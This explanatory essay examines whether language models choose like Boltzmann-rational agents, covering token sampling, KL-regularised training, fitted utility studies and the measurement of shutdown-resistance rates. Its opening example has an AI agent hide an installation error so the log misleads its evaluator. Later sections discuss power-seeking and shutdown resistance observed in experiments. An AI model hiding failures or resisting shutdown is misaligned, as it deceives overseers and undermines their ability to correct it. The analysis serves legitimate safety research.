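Suppose a person compares two failed attempts by an AI agent to install some software. One attempt leaves an error message in the log and the other hides it. The person values a successful installation at 4 and a failed one at 0. They recognise the first attempt as a failure, but the clean log makes them 90% confident that the second succeeded, so they value it at 3.6. At T = 1, they choose the attempt with the hidden error 97% of the time. A reward function fitted to such choices scores that attempt 3.6 higher than the other, although both are worth 0.

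Making the person more rational makes this worse. At T = 0.5, they act more consistently on what they believe, so they choose the hidden failure 99.9% of the time. Developers could correct the inference if they knew that a clean log makes the person 90% confident that the installation succeeded. They could then treat the log-odds of 3.6 at T = 1 as 0.9 times the value of a successful installation, which gives the correct value of 4 and no reward for hiding errors.

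## Do language models choose in this way?

Language models resemble Boltzmann-rational agents in three ways. They pick each token with a softmax, developers often train them toward an exponential reweighting of an earlier model's distribution over complete answers, and researchers can fit random utility models to the preferences they express when choosing among described options. None of these resemblances shows that a model picks plans with probabilities that grow exponentially with expected utility.

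### Sampling one token at a time

A language model writes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks token i with probability

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(uⱼ/τ)

where uᵢ is the token's logit, the sum runs over the vocabulary, and τ is the sampling temperature. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this is exactly a random utility model with Gumbel errors, in which the logits take the place of utilities. Economists have to infer a person's utilities from choices, but anyone who has a model's weights can read its logits directly.

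However, a logit is a score for a token and need not reflect the consequences of choosing that token. A model is first trained to predict text, so a token can have a high logit just because it is common in that context. Later training changes the logits, but τ still affects only how the software draws the next token.

The difference shows up even in short answers. Suppose a model starts its answer with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time. "Yes" has ten equally likely endings and "No" has only one, so the most likely complete answer starts with "No". Setting τ to 0.5 squares the token probabilities and rescales them, which raises the chance of "Yes" to 69%. Doing the same to the probabilities of the eleven complete answers would lower it to 18%. As τ approaches zero, the chance that the model starts with "Yes" approaches 100%, so it almost never gives its most likely complete answer.

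A low sampling temperature makes a model more predictable without making it a maximiser. If two labels stand for the same option and one has a logit 0.33 higher, the model picks that label 58% of the time at τ = 1 and 79% of the time at τ = 0.25, so it becomes more consistent about a choice that doesn't matter. At very high τ, the model's output approaches a random string of tokens, whereas a one-draw agent at a high temperature still carries out its plan competently.

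Many models also reason at length before they answer. Once a model has written out its reasoning, its final answer may be nearly certain, even if the reasoning leads to different answers in separate runs. Lowering τ only for the last token would then do little to make those answers more consistent.

### Training toward a Boltzmann distribution

Developers often fine-tune a model to earn a high reward while penalising it for departing from a reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training. With the usual KL penalty, this is Ortega and Braun's objective with complete answers as the options. The ideal solution is therefore the reference-policy rule from earlier, which multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by exp(r/T) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward and T is the strength of the penalty.

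A model that reached this solution would choose among whole answers as a Boltzmann-rational agent with a default. Paraphrases would be less of a problem for it than for the ordinary Boltzmann rule. If ten paraphrases have the same reward, their combined weight depends on how often the reference policy produces any of them, not on how many there are.

The ideal model could still write one token at a time. Adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text, so drawing a whole answer is equivalent to drawing each token according to the soft value of what could follow. This equivalence requires the sampling temperature τ to be 1, because τ and T have different effects. Suppose the reference policy gives a one-token answer that is good (reward 2) 10% of the time and bad (reward 0) 90% of the time. At T = 1, the ideal model gives the good answer 45% of the time. Halving T raises this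 to 86%. Halving τ instead lowers it to 40%, because it amplifies the differences between the reference policy's probabilities as well as the effect of the reward.

The exponential comes from the particular penalty. Pitis notes that any convex penalty leads to a valid version of the soft Bellman equation, so a developer who used a different penalty would train toward a different rule.

Actual training only approximates the solution, partly because the algorithm learns from answers that the model produces. Suppose nearly all answers have a reward of zero, but one answer, which the reference policy gives once in a billion tries, has a reward of 13.8T. The ideal model would give that answer about once in a thousand tries. A training run that samples a million answers from something close to the reference policy has only about a 0.1% chance of including it.

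Training can't adjust the probability of each answer separately, because the same weights produce all of them. Rewarding one answer changes the probability of similar answers, including answers to prompts that never came up in training. Developers may also stop this stage of training early or follow it with others that use different rewards.

### Choosing between portfolios

To measure preferences, researchers can describe some options and ask a model to pick one. Buchanan and Foster gave twelve models pairs of investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation, and required an answer of a single token, A or B. They assumed that a portfolio with expected return m and standard deviation s, both in percentage points, has the utility

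V = m − ρ(m² + s²)

where ρ measures risk aversion. The log-odds of choosing A over B are then κ(V_A − V_B)/τ, where κ says how strongly a difference in utility affects the logits.

Many models favour an option because of its label or position. The researchers therefore presented every pair in both orders and separated the effect of position from that of the portfolios. For seven open-weight models, they read the logits for 680 pairs. For five proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, they asked about each of 400 pairs 20 times in each order.

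We can infer only the ratio κ/τ from choices alone, but here the researchers set τ to 1. Their formula also defines one unit of utility as one percentage point of expected return, so we can express 1/κ as a temperature in points of return, as in the table. The independence index in the fourth column measures whether the odds between two portfolios stay the same when a third, worse than both, is added. It is 1 if the odds stay the same and approaches 0 the more they shift. The last column gives the approximate size of the shift in points of return, calculated from the index and κ.

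| Model | Risk aversion ρ | Temperature in points of return | Independence index | Approximate shift in points of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.004 | 0.7 | 0.12 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 2.6 | 0.30 | 4.5 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 3.8 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.011 | 10 | 0.82 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.009 | 26 | 0.92 | 4.1 |

The sampling temperature was the same for all five models, yet their temperatures over portfolios differ by a factor of nearly 40. The fit also distinguishes between models that choose an option equally often. For example, when one portfolio has a return of 6 and a standard deviation of 15, and a riskier one has 12 and 35, GPT-4o and Ministral each choose the riskier portfolio about a third of the time, according to the fitted numbers. They do so for different reasons, since GPT-4o is nearly indifferent but responds sharply to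 small differences, while Ministral clearly prefers the safer portfolio but responds weakly.

The choices were very orderly in some ways. Once the researchers had corrected for position, all twelve models favoured a portfolio with both a higher return and less risk than the alternative, and cycles of preference were rare. All the models were also risk-averse.

The clearest failures were violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the condition that leads to the Boltzmann rule. Every answer came from a softmax, but a softmax keeps the odds between two options constant only while their logits stay the same. Adding a portfolio changes the prompt, so the model computes new logits. A model can therefore follow the Boltzmann rule for every token and still violate it when choosing between portfolios.

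The index makes some of these differences look larger than they are. A model that ignored the portfolios and always picked at random would score a perfect 1. Llama scores highest of the twelve largely because its choices respond weakly to everything. Measured in points of return, its shift is more than twice Gemma's. When both portfolios were identical, GPT-4o almost always chose the same one of the two labels. The general power-seeking theorem covers rules that depend only on expected utilities, so it doesn't cover a chooser that also responds to labels.

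Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to reproduce the log-odds of a Boltzmann-rational investor. The targets for ρ were 0.0001 and 0.0045, and the trained models' estimated values on new pairs were 0.000087 and 0.00456. They report that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but the targets are about four standard errors from the estimates, well outside such intervals, though the differences are small in practice. The independence index was 0.95 for one model and 0.80 for the other, so the training made them more like the ideal without removing the effect of an irrelevant portfolio.

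These results cover only investment decisions that a model makes without reasoning first. Reasoning could change both its preferences and the noise in its choices.

### A utility function for 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models about a much wider range of outcomes. They wrote 500 descriptions, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and had the models choose between pairs of them. Their model of choice gives each outcome x a normally distributed utility with its own mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), so that

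P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The means represent preferences, and the standard deviations represent noise. Because the errors are normal and can differ in size between outcomes, this is not the Boltzmann rule. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by 10 leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the scale is a matter of convention.

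The fit improved as the models became more capable. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle. Their utilities for lotteries were also closer to the average utilities of the prizes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

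Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. The evidence for consistent rankings is fairly strong, but a consistent ranking needn't guide a model's actions. A model could learn from its training text which outcomes people usually describe as better, and apply that ranking when asked. The researchers suspect that shared training data explains why larger models have similar utilities. The open-ended questions provide some evidence that the rankings affect a model's other answers, but giving those answers had no consequences.

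Mazeika and colleagues also blurred preference and noise by presenting each pair in both orders and combining the counts. Suppose a model prefers x to y by 1 in log-odds, but being listed first adds 4 to an option's log-odds. The model picks x 99% of the time when x comes first and 5% of the time when x comes second. The average is 52%, which looks like near-indifference. Without the effect of position, the model would pick x 73% of the time, and Buchanan and Foster's correction would recover this figure.

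Mazeika and colleagues also scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI, and correlated these scores with the models' utilities. The correlation was moderately positive for non-coercive power and showed no trend with model capability. For coercive power, it was strongly negative in the larger models, with some exceptions. The researchers also asked about futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models disliked the reversal more when the original preference was strong, but the researchers caution that this doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

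### Separating preferences from mistakes in games

If a model has a utility function, that function should help predict what the model does in a different task. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested this with Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model played three games with a scripted partner whose rule it knew. In one, the players could pay to increase their combined earnings. In another, they had to contribute enough to avoid the risk of a shared loss. In the third, they drew on a resource they could deplete.

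The fitted utility function has weights for money, inequality and the environment, and another parameter divides the weight on money between the player and its partner. The absolute values of these three weights add up to 1, which fixes the scale.

The choice rule allows for several kinds of imperfection. The model may discount later rounds, tend to repeat its last action, or make Boltzmann errors. It may also plan only one step ahead, with probability ω, or ignore the values altogether, with probability ε. The probability of one of the eleven actions is then

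P(a) = (1 − ε)[ (1 − ω) p_full(a) + ω p_one(a) ] + ε/11

where p_full and p_one are the probabilities with full and one-step planning. The last term matters for safety because it sets a minimum for every action. If ε is 0.11, the model takes each action at least 1% of the time, however bad it is, whereas Boltzmann errors become rarer as the stakes rise.

Abels and colleagues also fitted the utility function to choices in 15 tests of preferences, ten established and five of their own design, such as dividing money between oneself and someone else. With no instructions about what to value, all three models gave their partner's money about the same weight as their own in the tests, but almost none in the games. They also gave the environment less weight in the games than in the tests. The difference persisted in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so poor planning can't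 fully explain it.

Parameters fitted to one game were better at predicting choices in another. Without refitting, they usually predicted the chosen action at least as accurately as a perfect planner given the preferences the researchers had told the language model to have. The full model, which allowed for mistakes, also predicted choices in new scenarios better than one that fitted preferences but assumed almost no noise.

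Even so, the same instructions didn't produce the same preferences in every game. When the researchers told models to care only about the environment, the estimated weight on the environment averaged 0.99 in the game about avoiding a loss, but only 0.42 in the game with the shared resource.

The next table compares how the three studies define preference, noise and the scale of utility.

| Study | Preference | Noise | Scale |
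|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan and Foster | The effect of return and risk on the log-odds | Random sampling at τ = 1 | One unit is one percentage point of return |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Each outcome's mean utility | Each outcome's own normal error | A convention |
| Abels and colleagues | Weights on money, inequality and the environment | Boltzmann errors, lapses, short planning and habit | Absolute weights add up to 1 |

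Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't uniquely separate preferences from mistakes. A low contribution could reflect either selfishness or short-sighted planning. Their starting assumptions also favour low noise, with temperatures of about 0.05 or less. At 0.05, a purely selfish player would be 7.4 times as likely to choose an action as one worth one token less. The method will therefore tend to attribute odd choices to preferences when the data are ambiguous.

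### Are the failures consistent or scattered?

We can also look at noise without fitting a utility function, by asking a model the same question many times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into a consistent part and a scattered part:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the model's average departure from the correct answer, and variance is how much its answers differ between runs. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it is near 0 for a model that always makes the same mistake and near 1 for a model whose mistakes have no pattern.

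Suppose a Boltzmann-rational agent chooses between two options and picks the correct one with probability p. If we score a correct choice as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the average squared error is 1 − p. Bias² is (1 − p)² and variance is p(1 − p), so error-incoherence equals p.

| Agent | Chooses wrongly | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Values the wrong option more, by 2T | 88% | 0.12 |
| Values the correct option more, by 2T | 12% | 0.88 |
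| Values the correct option more, by 4T | 2% | 0.98 |

We would expect scattered failures from a noisy agent with the right goal, and consistent failures from an agent with the wrong one. But the incoherence measure also rises as the agent with the right goal becomes more reliable, so a model can be rated more "incoherent" while its behaviour becomes less random.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 samples per question. They mainly used versions of the measure that compare whole probability distributions or the results of software tests. Failures were more scattered on questions that took more reasoning or more actions. Such questions are also harder, so the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. The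 long attempts were more scattered than the short ones, although their accuracy was similar.

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as scattered as those of smaller models, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an optimiser moving step by step toward a minimum. As these networks grew, bias and variance both fell, but bias fell faster, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

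Averaging several attempts reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts but did not change bias. Averaging works for exam questions, but an agent usually can't repeat an irreversible action and take the average.

Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced systems will fail more like industrial accidents than like competent pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence supports this for tasks with a known correct answer, where they believe developers rewarded roughly the right thing. They warn that if the training objective itself is wrong, bias could dominate as models become more capable, because better optimisation removes the other errors. Their experiments don't cover this case, which is the one that worries people most about power-seeking. The frontier models they tested also date from 2025, and more capable ones have since appeared.

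### What rates of shutdown resistance can show

Sonnet 4 answered a safety question about disconnection differently in nearly every sample. Such open questions have no agreed correct answer, so the researchers could measure only how much the answers varied. Differences in wording also don't necessarily mean that a model would act differently.

An experiment that records actions avoids this difficulty, but very different behaviours can produce the same overall rate. If a model resists shutdown in 30% of runs, it may resist 30% of the time on every prompt, or always on 30% of the prompts and never on the rest. In their shutdown tests, Cullen and colleagues also counted the prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely option, which helps to distinguish these cases. After training, there were hardly any such prompts, so Qwen's remaining tendency to influence shutdown came from small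 probabilities on many prompts.

Changing the sampling temperature τ can provide a similar check when the model chooses between two options with a single token. If a model resists 10% of the time on every prompt at τ = 1, it should resist about 1% of the time at τ = 0.5 and 25% at τ = 2. If it instead nearly always resists on a tenth of the prompts and almost never on the others, the overall rate should hardly change. No such formula exists for an agent that reasons and acts over many steps, so researchers would have to measure the rate at each temperature.

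A small number of runs can't rule out a low rate of resistance. If a model never resists in 100 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as 3%.

Inferring a utility function from a rate is much harder. Under the Boltzmann rule with two options, a resistance rate of 10% implies that the model's utility for compliance is 2.2T higher than for resistance. But a model that strongly favours compliance and picks at random in a fifth of its runs would also resist 10% of the time. To distinguish them, researchers could make the model give up something it otherwise pursues whenever it resists. If that loss lowers the utility of resistance by 2T, the Boltzmann-rational model's rate falls to about 1.5%, while the other model's rate stays at 10%.

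It also matters why a model resists shutdown. It might value staying on for its own sake, or only because shutdown would interrupt its task, in which case the resistance should disappear once the task is finished. Mazeika and colleagues made a similar comparison using stated preferences. They described situations that made good outcomes more or less likely, and found that larger models valued these situations much as if they were means to those outcomes. The pattern disappeared when they replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones.

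Even if a model chooses an option less often as its drawbacks grow, this reveals the model's preferences only in the situations tested. The models in Abels and colleagues' experiments were generous in tests of preference but selfish in games, so a model's answers to hypothetical questions about shutdown may be poor evidence of what it would do in the middle of a task.
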